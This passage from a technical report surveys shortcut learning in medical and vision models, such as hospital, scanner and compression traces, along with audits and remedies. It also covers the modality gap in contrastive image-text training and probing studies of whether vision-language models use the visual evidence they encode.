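Cropping out the metal markers would not have helped much. The network that identified hospitals divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Data from a single hospital can contain such traces too. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

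Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research teams created a much worse version of the problem by taking all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks trained on a dataset from a single Spanish region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected that dataset to be safer. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, an early public dataset. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither difference, though they may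 contain other shortcuts.

### Camera and compression traces in vision encoders

Vision encoders trained on millions of everyday photos also pick up such traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 of these encoders with linear probes. Those trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, stored the most information about the traces. For some of these, a probe identified the strength of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing more than 80% of the time, compared with 17 to 33% for guessing.

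Camera settings are harder to test fairly because photographers choose them to suit the subject, so a probe might predict a long lens because the photo shows a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid the central 95% of each photo, which left too little for the encoders to recognize the subject. They also put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training data or the test data. Probes on all the caption-trained encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and on some more than 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing.

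Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. They used three main measures:

- Metadata prediction is the accuracy of a linear probe that infers a camera or processing setting from the representation.
- Semantic prediction distraction is how much such a setting interferes with recognizing what the picture shows.
- Cramér's V is the strength of the correlation between settings and content in the training data. It runs from 0, if they are independent, to 1, if the content fully determines the setting or the reverse.

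To measure distraction by JPEG compression, the team classified each test picture by its neighbours, the reference pictures with the most similar representations. In one run, the reference pictures from the correct category had the same JPEG setting as the test picture, and those from all other categories had a different one. In the other run, the wrong categories shared the setting instead. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy:

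SPD = |A(correct category shares the setting) − A(wrong categories share it)|

An encoder that ignored compression would score zero. For cameras, the team used 730 pairs of photos, with each pair showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and an older digital camera.

Cramér's V is √(χ² / (n · (k − 1))), where χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence, n is the number of images, and k is the smaller of the number of settings and the number of content categories. For the two hospitals and the disease above, V is 0.43. For JPEG settings and picture categories, it was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on the larger collection stored more metadata and were more affected by it. The two collections also differ in size and variety, so this comparison alone cannot establish the cause.

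The team therefore created the correlation artificially. They combined eleven levels of JPEG quality with two levels of colour resolution to get 22 settings, and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to p. About 45 categories share each setting, so compression can narrow the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45, but cannot identify a single category.

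With p = 0, a probe on the trained network could hardly identify JPEG settings. It did better on a network trained on the unaltered photos, so even the weak correlation in the original collection had affected the network. Metadata prediction and distraction both increased as p rose. The network also became more sensitive to resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although the team had manipulated only JPEG settings. Accuracy on ordinary photos hardly changed at first and then fell. It rose on test photos with the same artificial correlation, so a developer who tested only on those photos would have ranked the networks in the wrong order.

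Captions can create the same problem. The team took about 40 million images that still had their camera data from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The team then built three subsets of 6.4 million images each, with V at 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166. Networks trained on the subset with the highest V were the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognizing content. Those trained on the subset with the lowest V were the best at recognizing content and usually the least affected by camera type. Metadata prediction followed V less clearly. The subsets necessarily contain different images, although most topics appear in similar proportions in all three.

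Networks can learn traces of image processing even when they are trained on artificial images. Researchers trained networks on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. A probe on these networks still identified the JPEG settings of real photos 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, probably because the generator had learned to reproduce the traces in its own training data.

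### An audit in four steps

Developers can look for shortcuts in this order:

1. Train a linear probe to predict each image's source from the representation.
2. Swap the trace between images while keeping the content fixed.
3. Test the system at a site that supplied no training data.
4. Remove the real signal and see whether the accuracy survives.

Predicting the source shows whether the representation contains the trace. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*. They passed breast X-rays from three datasets through identical software, which scaled the brightness, removed the background and turned every breast to face the same way. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder still identified the dataset with an AUC of 0.9998.

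The same team tried to improve a detector for a Canadian screening programme by adding abnormal cases from the other two datasets to its training data. On new images from the programme, the AUC fell from 0.737 to about 0.64 with either dataset and to 0.620 with both. The share of suspicious images the detector caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%. The team attributes the drop to the detector learning to recognize which dataset an image came from. This is plausible because every added image was abnormal, so the detector could treat traces of the other datasets as signs of abnormality, and abnormal images from the programme lack those traces.

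One of the paper's other results fits this explanation badly. The team also tested the detectors on sets that included abnormal cases from the added datasets. A detector that relied on the source would have ranked nearly all of those above the programme's healthy images, yet the AUC was only about 0.65. The added images also showed more obvious lesions in other populations, and one dataset consisted of scanned film, so the detector may have suffered simply from learning the wrong kind of example. Like any probe, source prediction cannot show whether the system uses the trace. It can also succeed because the patients really differ. (The section on testing the internal world model covers controls for probes.)

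Swapping a suspected trace between two inputs directly measures how much a system relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. To check whether any pasted patch would have the same effect, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

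Software can change the compression or size of any image, but swapping the camera or scanner requires two recordings of the same object. The comparison should include the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of the same tissue slides on different scanners, in which the AUC, a measure of ranking, stayed largely stable while the probabilities shifted. A patient could therefore cross a treatment threshold because of the scanner. Swapping tests only the traces that somebody has thought of, so a negative result for the marker doesn't show whether the system relies on compression.

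Testing a system at a site absent from its training data can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the system relied on a shortcut, because the new site may have different patients or label its images by different rules. DeGrave and colleagues checked one such explanation by counting only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

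A system that relies on a shortcut can still be accurate at a new site, because some cues are the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube when the X-ray is taken. A network that detects tubes could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A more demanding test set reverses the correlation between the cue and the disease. In the two-hospital example, it would contain sick patients from B and healthy ones from A, and the classifier that recognizes only the hospital would score an AUC of 0.

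For the last step, a developer could black out the lungs in every X-ray. The hospital classifier would still score 0.79, far too high for images without lungs. Löwens and colleagues did a similar test when they ran a driving planner without cameras. If the developer trains a new network on the blacked-out images, high accuracy proves that the dataset contains a shortcut, but the original network may not use it. If the developer instead tests the original network, high accuracy is strong evidence that it can work from other cues, but low accuracy may only mean that the black patches disrupt it. The outline of a patch can also reveal the size of the lungs. Compression and noise affect the whole image, so blacking out the lungs also removes part of the trace they leave.

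### Stored traces that do no harm, and some that help

A stored trace is arguably harmless unless the system uses it, and Bender and colleagues' results support this. When they trained a network on data in which device and disease were uncorrelated, its accuracy stayed stable on every test set, even though its early layers still contained plenty of information about the device. The share of healthy people it classified correctly differed by 7 percentage points between the devices, which could be chance. After training with a correlation of −0.5, the difference was 50 points. Stojnić and colleagues observed a similar pattern inside their networks. After ordinary training, information about JPEG settings peaked in the middle layers and then fell somewhat, but after training with a strong correlation, it kept increasing up to the last layer.

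This is a good defence of a finished system that has passed a swap test, but a weaker one of an encoder that other people will build on, because their data may contain a correlation that the original data did not. In Bender and colleagues' experiments, bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, which can arise by chance in a small dataset. Each new system built on the encoder therefore needs its own audit.

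Traces can also be useful. Generated images differ from photographs in fine pixel patterns, and encoders sensitive to these patterns are better at telling the two apart. Stojnić and colleagues' network with ordinary training averaged 57.3% accuracy across 19 tests, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained with a strong JPEG correlation did noticeably better, although they were worse at recognizing content. A developer who needs both abilities can use two encoders.

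Even the hospital can be legitimate evidence. If disease is more common at hospital A, a patient there is more likely to be sick, and a good prior should reflect that. But the doctors at A already know where they work, and knowing the hospital does not help them decide which of their patients to treat first. An adjustment learned from past data also becomes wrong when the disease rate changes. Entering the current rate as a separate, visible number keeps the benefit and lets the hospital update the rate.

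### What the remedies achieve

Augmentation randomly changes training images to make traces unreliable. Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the trace from the representation and adjusts the representation until that classifier fails. Stojnić and colleagues compared the two methods on the same network, using random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale as the augmentation.

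| | JPEG setting identified (guessing: 16.7%) | Content recognized | Distraction by JPEG | By resizing | By camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 points | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Each method reduced every kind of distraction by at least a third and lowered accuracy by about one point. Adversarial removal also reduced distraction from resizing and cameras, although the team had trained it only against JPEG settings. The settings were still readable after either method. Augmentation also improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, from 26.4 to 30.0% on sketches. It is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no record of the traces, but it can destroy real evidence, such as the diagnostic information in the colours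 of stained tissue.

Balanced sampling changes how often the network receives each combination of label and trace, so that the trace no longer predicts the label. Feature disentanglement divides the representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the trace, and penalizes any statistical dependence between them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares these methods when label and trace are very strongly correlated. In one experiment, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and 95% of the training X-rays showed either men with fluid or women without it. In another, it had to find deposits in eye scans, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated a scanner's noise. The table gives the AUC on test sets with the correlation reversed.

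| Remedy | Chest X-rays (shortcut: sex) | Eye scans (shortcut: filter) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Disentanglement by distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| The same, with balanced sampling | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Disentanglement by mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Without a remedy, the chest X-ray network did worse than guessing. Its score of 0.79 on the ordinary test set had not revealed this failure. Balanced sampling alone achieved most of the possible gain on the X-rays, and the small differences among the best methods are within the variation between training runs. But balanced sampling did not erase the trace. A simple classifier could still infer the patient's sex from the diagnostic part of the representation 67% of the time, compared with 54% when distance correlation was also used to disentangle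 the representation. Adversarial removal worked well against compression but was much less effective here.

Balancing is harder when one combination is rare. To give hospital B the same disease rate as hospital A, a developer would have to show the network each of B's ten sick patients 51 times, and the network might memorize them. Lowering A's rate to B's 1% would mean discarding 333 of A's 340 sick patients. Collecting more sick patients from B is slower but better. In the early COVID-19 datasets, balancing was impossible because neither source contained both sick and healthy patients. Adversarial removal fails there too, since removing all information about the source also removes the label.

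Another approach is to compare recordings of the same object by different instruments, because any difference between them must come from the instruments. *Learning What's Real* (Mercader-Perez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) uses images of the same galaxies from two telescope surveys to separate each galaxy's appearance from the telescope's effects.

In pathology, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* applied the idea to seven large models that read tissue slides. The training data showed the same 16,278 tissue locations under different combinations of stain and scanner. Fine-tuning drew the representations of each location together and pushed different locations apart. To measure the effect, the paper used a robustness index based on each image's nearest neighbours in the representation:

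RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another medical centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. An index below 0.5 means that an image's neighbours more often share only its centre than only its class, which is its tissue or cancer type. The seven models scored between 0.470 and 0.861 before fine-tuning and between 0.836 and 0.909 afterwards. The index probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because the developers also used it to decide when to stop training. On tests without this weakness, all seven models also improved on average at predicting gene activity and at classifying slides, although the predicted probabilities of several became less reliable.

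An average index can also hide individual failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured robustness image by image and found that no model was robust on every image. The measure needs only the models' representations, so before training a diagnostic classifier, a hospital can find the images whose representations reflect the medical centre more than the biology.

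## Testing systems that combine images, text and other inputs

In some pathology models, an image's nearest neighbours come from the same hospital more often than they show the same disease. Similarly, in models that process both pictures and text, a caption's nearest neighbours are usually other captions, even if the collection contains a photo of exactly what the caption describes. Researchers call this separation between text and images the modality gap.

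A model has a modality gap if it places all photos in one region of its representation space and all captions in another. Two other problems are easy to confuse with this gap. Suppose a model receives a photo of a truck whose left indicator is on, with the caption "a truck on a motorway". The caption omits the indicator, so the two inputs carry unequal information. If the model's activations encode the lit left indicator but it answers "right" when asked which indicator is on, it has failed to use its input. A model can have a wide modality gap and still answer every question about the truck correctly, so each problem needs its own test.

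### How contrastive training works

An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder outputs for a whole picture or text. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and it scales every embedding to length 1. The dot product x·y of two embeddings x and y is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Contrastive training takes a batch of captioned pictures and adjusts both encoders so that each picture matches its own caption better than the others. For picture i, the model gives the correct caption the probability

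P = exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ)

The loss is the average of −log P from pictures to captions and from captions to pictures. The temperature τ sets how much small differences count. In CLIP, it ended up at 0.01.

At that temperature, the right caption can get nearly all the probability even when its embedding is far from the picture's. Suppose their cosine is 0.30, and the picture's cosine with each of 999 other captions is 0.20. The right caption gets 96% of the probability, although it lies 73 degrees from the picture. With τ = 1, it would get only about 0.1%.

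Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to describe the gap as a general phenomenon. They measured it as the distance between the average picture embedding and the average text embedding:

gap = ‖mean(x) − mean(y)‖

For CLIP and 5,000 captioned photos, the gap between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 2. Shuffling the captions among the photos would leave both averages unchanged, so a gap of zero does not show that pictures lie near their own captions. The average cosine similarity of the matching pairs is therefore worth reporting too.

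### Competing explanations for the gap

Liang and colleagues began with initialisation, the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image encoder, the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings averaged 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, so the gap exists before training starts.

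Researchers trained two CLIP models from scratch to test how much initialisation affects the gap between image and text embeddings. In the ordinary model, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. In the other, they rotated the text embeddings at the start to bring the gap close to zero, and training widened it to 0.75. Initialisation therefore accounts for part of the gap, but training can also create one.

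Moving CLIP's picture and text embeddings closer together raised the loss at a temperature of τ = 0.01 but not at high temperatures. Mismatched pairs may also contribute. In a simulation with six pairs, two pictures lay closer to each other's captions than to their own, and closing the gap between picture and text embeddings raised the loss until the mismatch was removed. Real datasets contain annotation errors and captions that fit several pictures, but a simulation this small cannot show how much these contribute.

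Later experiments suggested that the loss plays a larger role in causing the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated training without the previously proposed factors, still found a gap and suggested renaming it the "contrastive gap". In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen also removed the difference between input types. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained both on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At τ = 0.01, the embeddings overlapped at the start but separated almost immediately. The team attributes this to the standard loss, which compares pictures only with captions, so the encoders can reduce the similarity of wrong pairs just by moving their embeddings apart.

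Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that the gap between image and text embeddings arises mainly because images contain more information than their captions. They made pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, and wrote captions that mentioned some or all of these features. More complete captions produced a smaller gap, and with full captions training closed even a large initial gap. With real web images, deleting half or three quarters of each caption widened the gap. When captions omit details, the image encoder cannot predict which ones they mention, so it cannot match the captions exactly, and training lowers the loss by pushing wrong pairs apart. This also makes the model's probabilities less certain, which is appropriate when captions reveal little.

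In the digit experiment, Mager and colleagues gave both encoders the same type of picture, but they applied cropping, rotation and noise to each copy separately, so neither copy contained everything in the other. Both results fit the view that the loss creates a gap when the temperature is low and a perfect match is impossible.

Theorists also disagree about what causes the modality gap. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the gap disappears at the lowest possible loss, even if the embeddings lie in cones. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which each input type uses only some of the available dimensions. But if this collapse confines images and texts to different planes, a gap equal to the smallest angle between the planes remains at the lowest possible loss. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is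 the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, produced a gap from embeddings that started out equally spread in all directions. In their analysis, two tight, distant clusters lose their spread along the line between them, and the loss then hardly pulls them along that line. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Yi and colleagues describe where the loss is lowest, while Chowers and colleagues describe where training stops.

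### Whether closing the gap helps

Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that smaller gaps went with better performance after they controlled for factors such as model size. Without those controls, models with larger gaps did slightly better on the tests, but larger models tend to have both larger gaps and better scores. More recent studies have changed the gap directly, and their results depend on the task.

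In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) added terms to the loss that pull the members of each matching pair together and spread different pairs apart. In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied captioning models that are trained on text embeddings alone but given audio embeddings in use. This works only if the two kinds of embedding are interchangeable.

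| Work | Task | Effect of reducing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grassucci and colleagues | Matching photos and captions | Correct first results fell from 74.6 to 70.3% |
| Grassucci and colleagues | Grouping photos and captions by topic | Cluster score rose from 13.0 to 23.6 out of 100 |
| Grassucci and colleagues | Writing captions | Quality score rose from 153.2 to 160.9 |
| Chowers and colleagues | Classifying photos and answering questions | No change on clean inputs, more stable answers with noise |
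| Mager and colleagues | Matching photos and captions | About the same |
| Mager and colleagues | Classifying photos without further training | Better on all four benchmarks |
| Zhu and colleagues | Describing sounds after training on text | Close to training on paired sounds and captions |

A photo is matched correctly if the right caption is closer to it than the others are, so matching depends only on the order of the distances. Grouping depends on the distances themselves, and a gap between photos and captions puts every photo farther from the captions on its topic. A fall of 4.3 points in matching would matter to anyone running an image search, though Grassucci and colleagues describe matching as largely unaffected.

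Chowers and colleagues moved the text embeddings towards the pictures in a direction perpendicular to all differences between captions. The squared distance from a picture to a caption is then d² + g², where g is the gap and d is the distance in the other directions. Reducing g shortens every distance without changing the order. Noise e along the gap turns g² into

(g + e)² = g² + 2ge + e²

so a wide gap magnifies the noise. Suppose d² is 0.50 for the right caption and 0.54 for a wrong one, and noise of 0.03 affects only the right one. With g = 0.8, the noise adds 0.049 and the wrong caption wins. With g = 0.1, it adds only 0.007, and the right caption stays closer. In experiments, closing the gap also made models more resistant to rounding of the embeddings and to rephrased answers, although rephrasing does not meet the assumptions of the proof.

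Crude shifts of image and text embeddings often fail to align them usefully. Schrodi and colleagues found that two dimensions were enough to separate pictures from texts perfectly. Deleting the dimensions that differed most closed the gap but lowered accuracy. One reason is that the two encoders order their neighbours differently, so no simple shift can line them up. In audio models, Zhu and colleagues found that aligning the average sound and text embeddings brought limited gains, and that keeping only the directions in which sound and text vary together worked better.

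The gap matters most in systems that search, group or exchange embeddings of different types. Its size does not indicate whether a model has interpreted a particular picture correctly.

### What captions leave out

By the data processing inequality, a caption generated from a photo alone cannot contain more information about the scene than the photo does, and in practice it contains far less. Most captions name one or two prominent objects and few of their properties, so an image encoder trained on them learns to emphasize objects.

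Schrodi and colleagues measured this object bias by comparing how much a shared object and a shared attribute, such as a colour, raise the similarity of two embeddings. Most of the 98 models gave objects more weight. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that is in the picture. When the team trained five models on artificial digits, each with captions that always mentioned a different feature, each model became biased towards that feature. Word frequency does not explain the object bias, because attribute words are more common than object words in the web captions of LAION-2B.

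More complete captions reduced object bias. But models with less object bias were not reliably better at recognizing attributes, and models that were good at recognizing objects tended to be good at attributes too. Testing a model on lamps is therefore a better way to find out whether it can recognize their colour than relying on its bias score.

Models trained on text alone are the extreme case, because their input can include the sentence "lemons are sour" but never a taste or a colour. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. Agreement was closest for features unrelated to the senses or movement, such as emotional tone, weaker for sensory features, and weakest for actions of the body. Models also trained on images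 agreed better with people on visual features. This supports the idea that text omits part of what people learn from seeing, although these models also differ from text-only ones in other ways.

A model can answer many questions about images correctly using only what it learned from text. For example, if it has learned from text that bananas are usually yellow, it can answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana in a photo, without using the photo.

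### Attributing an error to missing or unused evidence

The fault table at the start of the report distinguishes a model that does not encode a fact from one that encodes it but does not use it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each fault is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in crowded photos from a set of 6,074 images.

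LLaVA and Qwen process the image patches before the question, so the activations at the patches depend only on the picture. Researchers applied each model's output layer to those activations to rank every word in the vocabulary. For a yellow object, the score was the share of other colour words that ranked below "yellow". A simple classifier combined the scores from all layers, and a second probe checked whether the model had located the object. Together, they separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

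The probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can miss evidence or be right by luck, the team also calculated a lower limit:

share of errors with evidence ≥ 1 − (miss rate on original images) / (miss rate on degraded images)

Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 20 of 100 errors. When the researchers add noise to the object in each picture, the probe finds none in 80. They assume that it would find none at least 80% of the time if the evidence were missing. If k of the original errors lack evidence, the probe finds none in at least 0.8k of them, so 0.8k cannot exceed 20 and k is at most 25. At least 75 of the errors therefore had the evidence. For the real models, the lower limits on the share of errors with evidence were 77.5% and 61.0%.

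The limits are only as good as that assumption, which nobody can check directly because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. A probe might also detect "yellow" in a patch because the patch shows a banana, whatever the banana's colour. Some independent support comes from an intervention that increased the model's attention to the right object. As expected, it corrected more of the errors with detected evidence (25.2%) than of those without (12%), but about three quarters of the supposedly usable evidence still went unused.

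### A blue banana and a blurred detail

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 493 pictures whose altered colours contradict the usual answer, such as a blue banana. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion. At the last layer, the colour in the picture outranked the usual colour in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Larger versions of the weakest models did much better, with InternVL2 rising from 58 to 87% and Qwen2-VL from 75 to 96%.

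The team compared each model's activations for the altered picture with those for an ordinary one. In eight of the ten models, the difference was about as large when the model gave the wrong colour as when it gave the right one. The other two were versions of LLaVA-1.5. In one, the difference was larger for wrong answers, and in the other it was larger for right answers. Linear probes could also recover the colour from early layers, almost equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong. The models had therefore encoded the unusual colour even when they answered with the usual one.

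To test whether these activations affect the answer, the team replaced those for the blue banana with those for a yellow one. In the nine models tested, this switched 60 to 84% of the answers to the usual colour. Replacing only the activations at the last word of the prompt, a common method for text models, had almost no effect. The experiment shows that the image activations influence the answer, but not why the models sometimes follow the prior instead. Adjusting the activations to favour the picture improved results by at most 3.8%.

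Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the model's output changed. If p is the probability of each possible next word before blurring and q is the probability afterwards, the measure is

VSI = Σ p · log(p / q)

Across six models and three benchmarks, the VSI was below 0.05 for 40 to 97% of the questions. Questions below this threshold count as insensitive, even if the model's confidence changes noticeably. For example, if its confidence in one of two answers falls from 90 to 80%, the VSI is only 0.037.

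Zhang then selected 83 questions on which blurring hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes on the six models' vision encoders distinguished blurred from clear images 72 to 79% of the time, but only 2 to 11% of the answers changed. This is weaker evidence of unused information than the work on colours, because detecting a blur does not require encoding the fact needed to answer the question. An unchanged answer may also be correct. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL had a higher error rate on the questions least affected by blurring than on those most affected (10.5% against 0%), but on another it had a lower one (15% against 25%).

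### When the encoder does lose the detail

Colour, material and shape are relatively easy to encode, but in Theodoridis and colleagues' driving images, even a probe could barely detect which way a nearby pedestrian was walking. Veikherman and colleagues estimate that 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's have no detectable evidence. Using their lower limit for the share of Qwen's errors with detectable evidence, the share without it could be as high as 39%.

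In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the questions that four models got wrong and gave each model a stronger model's description of the image. Separately, they had the stronger model reason from the weaker model's own description. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models. On MMMU, a benchmark of multimodal reasoning, better reasoning generally corrected more. A better description can supply a detail that the encoder lost, but it can also state one that the model encoded and ignored. The result therefore shows that vision limits these models, but not which part of the visual processing is at fault.

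Whether information is "missing" or "unused" can also depend on where in the network it is measured. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) tested whether newer models could find the counterpart of a marked shape or point in a second image, given four options. When the shapes were exact copies, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe at the position where the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. For matching parts of different objects, such as the same body part on two animals, the probe did no better than the model. A readout from the image regions was 16.3 points more accurate than that probe, so the information was in the network but had not reached the answer position.

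For the exact copies, removing or amplifying the signal that the probe had read changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model was evidently not using that signal. Training only the attention heads that compare the two images, 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on matching object parts by 25 to 28 points.

| Work | Models tested | Where the information was lost |
|---|---|---|
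| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Ten, including LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL | Mostly after encoding |
| Veikherman and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL | Mostly after encoding, with a substantial minority unclear or missing |
| Genpei Zhang | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Idefics3, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | After encoding, on questions chosen for low sensitivity |
| Yang and colleagues | Two Qwen models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 | Varies with the model and benchmark |
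| Zhaoning Zhang | Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 | Before or after the answer position, depending on the task |

Researchers could examine these models' activations because the weights are public. The percentages do not apply to the leading commercial models, which are much stronger and which outsiders can test only through their inputs and outputs.

### Four tests in order

For example, a model that processes insurance claims might receive a photo of a damaged car and a written report, and have to decide whether the dent is on the left or the right door. The easiest test to run comes first, and each later one checks for a failure that the earlier ones can miss.

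One test is to run the same claims with both inputs, with each alone and with neither. Suppose the model is right in 92% of cases with both, 90% with only the report, 85% with only the photo and 50% with neither. The model can use the photo when the report is missing, even though adding the photo to the report raises accuracy by only two points. Because the two inputs usually contain the same fact, removing one doesn't show which the model relies on when it has both. A blank image may also confuse a model that never received one in training, so it helps to repeat the test with a photo from another claim. If neither input contains the answer, the model should reply that it cannot tell. The leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested without images would have failed this part of the test.

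One way to test which input a model relies on is to make two inputs conflict. The tester pairs a photo of a dented left door with a report that describes the right one, and includes an equal number of cases with the sides swapped. The tester decides beforehand what the model should do, such as trust the photo or flag the contradiction, and then counts how often it follows each input. Conflicts with the model's prior expectations need separate examples, such as damage that rarely occurs on that type of car. The question's wording should also vary. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked which of two objects was smaller instead of which was bigger, agreement fell to 48 to 54%, which suggests that the models may have been matching keywords.

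One way to test whether a model uses an image is to change a single detail that determines the correct answer. Suppose a model is given a photo of a car with a dented door, along with a written report that doesn't say which side the dent is on, and is asked for the side. If the tester edits the photo to move the dent to the other door and changes nothing else, the answer should change. As a control, an edit of the same size somewhere irrelevant, such as the background, should leave the answer the same. Editing is more informative than blurring, because a model may reasonably keep its answer when a detail becomes hard to see, but not when the detail is replaced by its opposite. Counting each pair of original and edited photos as correct only if both answers are right also exposes a model that always answers "left", since it would score 50% on single photos and 0% on pairs.

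Blurring only the part of an image that is relevant to a question can show that a model isn't relying on that part, a failure that removing the whole image would hide. In a sample of 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's output stayed nearly the same in 41.5% of cases when only the relevant region was blurred, compared with 6% when the entire image was blurred.

When the answer does not change, testers can probe the encoder. They can first check the image that reaches the network, since resizing may have erased the dent. If the dent is still visible there, they can train probes on edited pairs from other claims and apply them at several points in the model, then repeat this with grey images. In Zhaoning Zhang's work, a probe tested on grey images was right at most 31.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, so most of its success had come from the pictures.

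| Where the dent's position is still readable | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the processed image | Preprocessing | A larger image or a crop of the doors |
| In the image, but at no point in the network | Vision encoder | A better encoder, or more training on such details |
| At the image patches, but not where the model answers | Transfer inside the language model | Training the attention heads that carry the detail |
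| Where the model answers, but without effect on the answer | Use of the evidence | Training on cases in which the photo contradicts the usual answer |

With a commercial model, a tester can ask for a detailed description of the photo before mentioning the door. The models Yang and colleagues tested scored on average only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower when they answered from such a description instead of the image. If the model describes the dent as being on the left and then answers "right", it had the evidence and did not use it. If it omits the dent, the tester can send a close-up of the door. If the model then answers correctly, it can recognize the dent when it is large enough, and the problem is probably resolution or attention.

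## Testing the internal world model directly

A driving system can encode a pedestrian correctly in one frame and lose track of her once she walks behind a van. To find such failures, a tester has to follow the system's internal state through a sequence of observations and actions, and compare it at each step with what the system could have inferred by then.

### What a correct internal state looks like

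A system with limited observations can match the world state only by luck, so it is fairer to test its internal state against the belief state its observations support. In the fog example, the probability of a pedestrian was 0.64 after an alarm and a silent frame. An internal state that encodes certainty that a pedestrian is present is wrong even when one is, because the road is empty in 36% of cases with the same observations.

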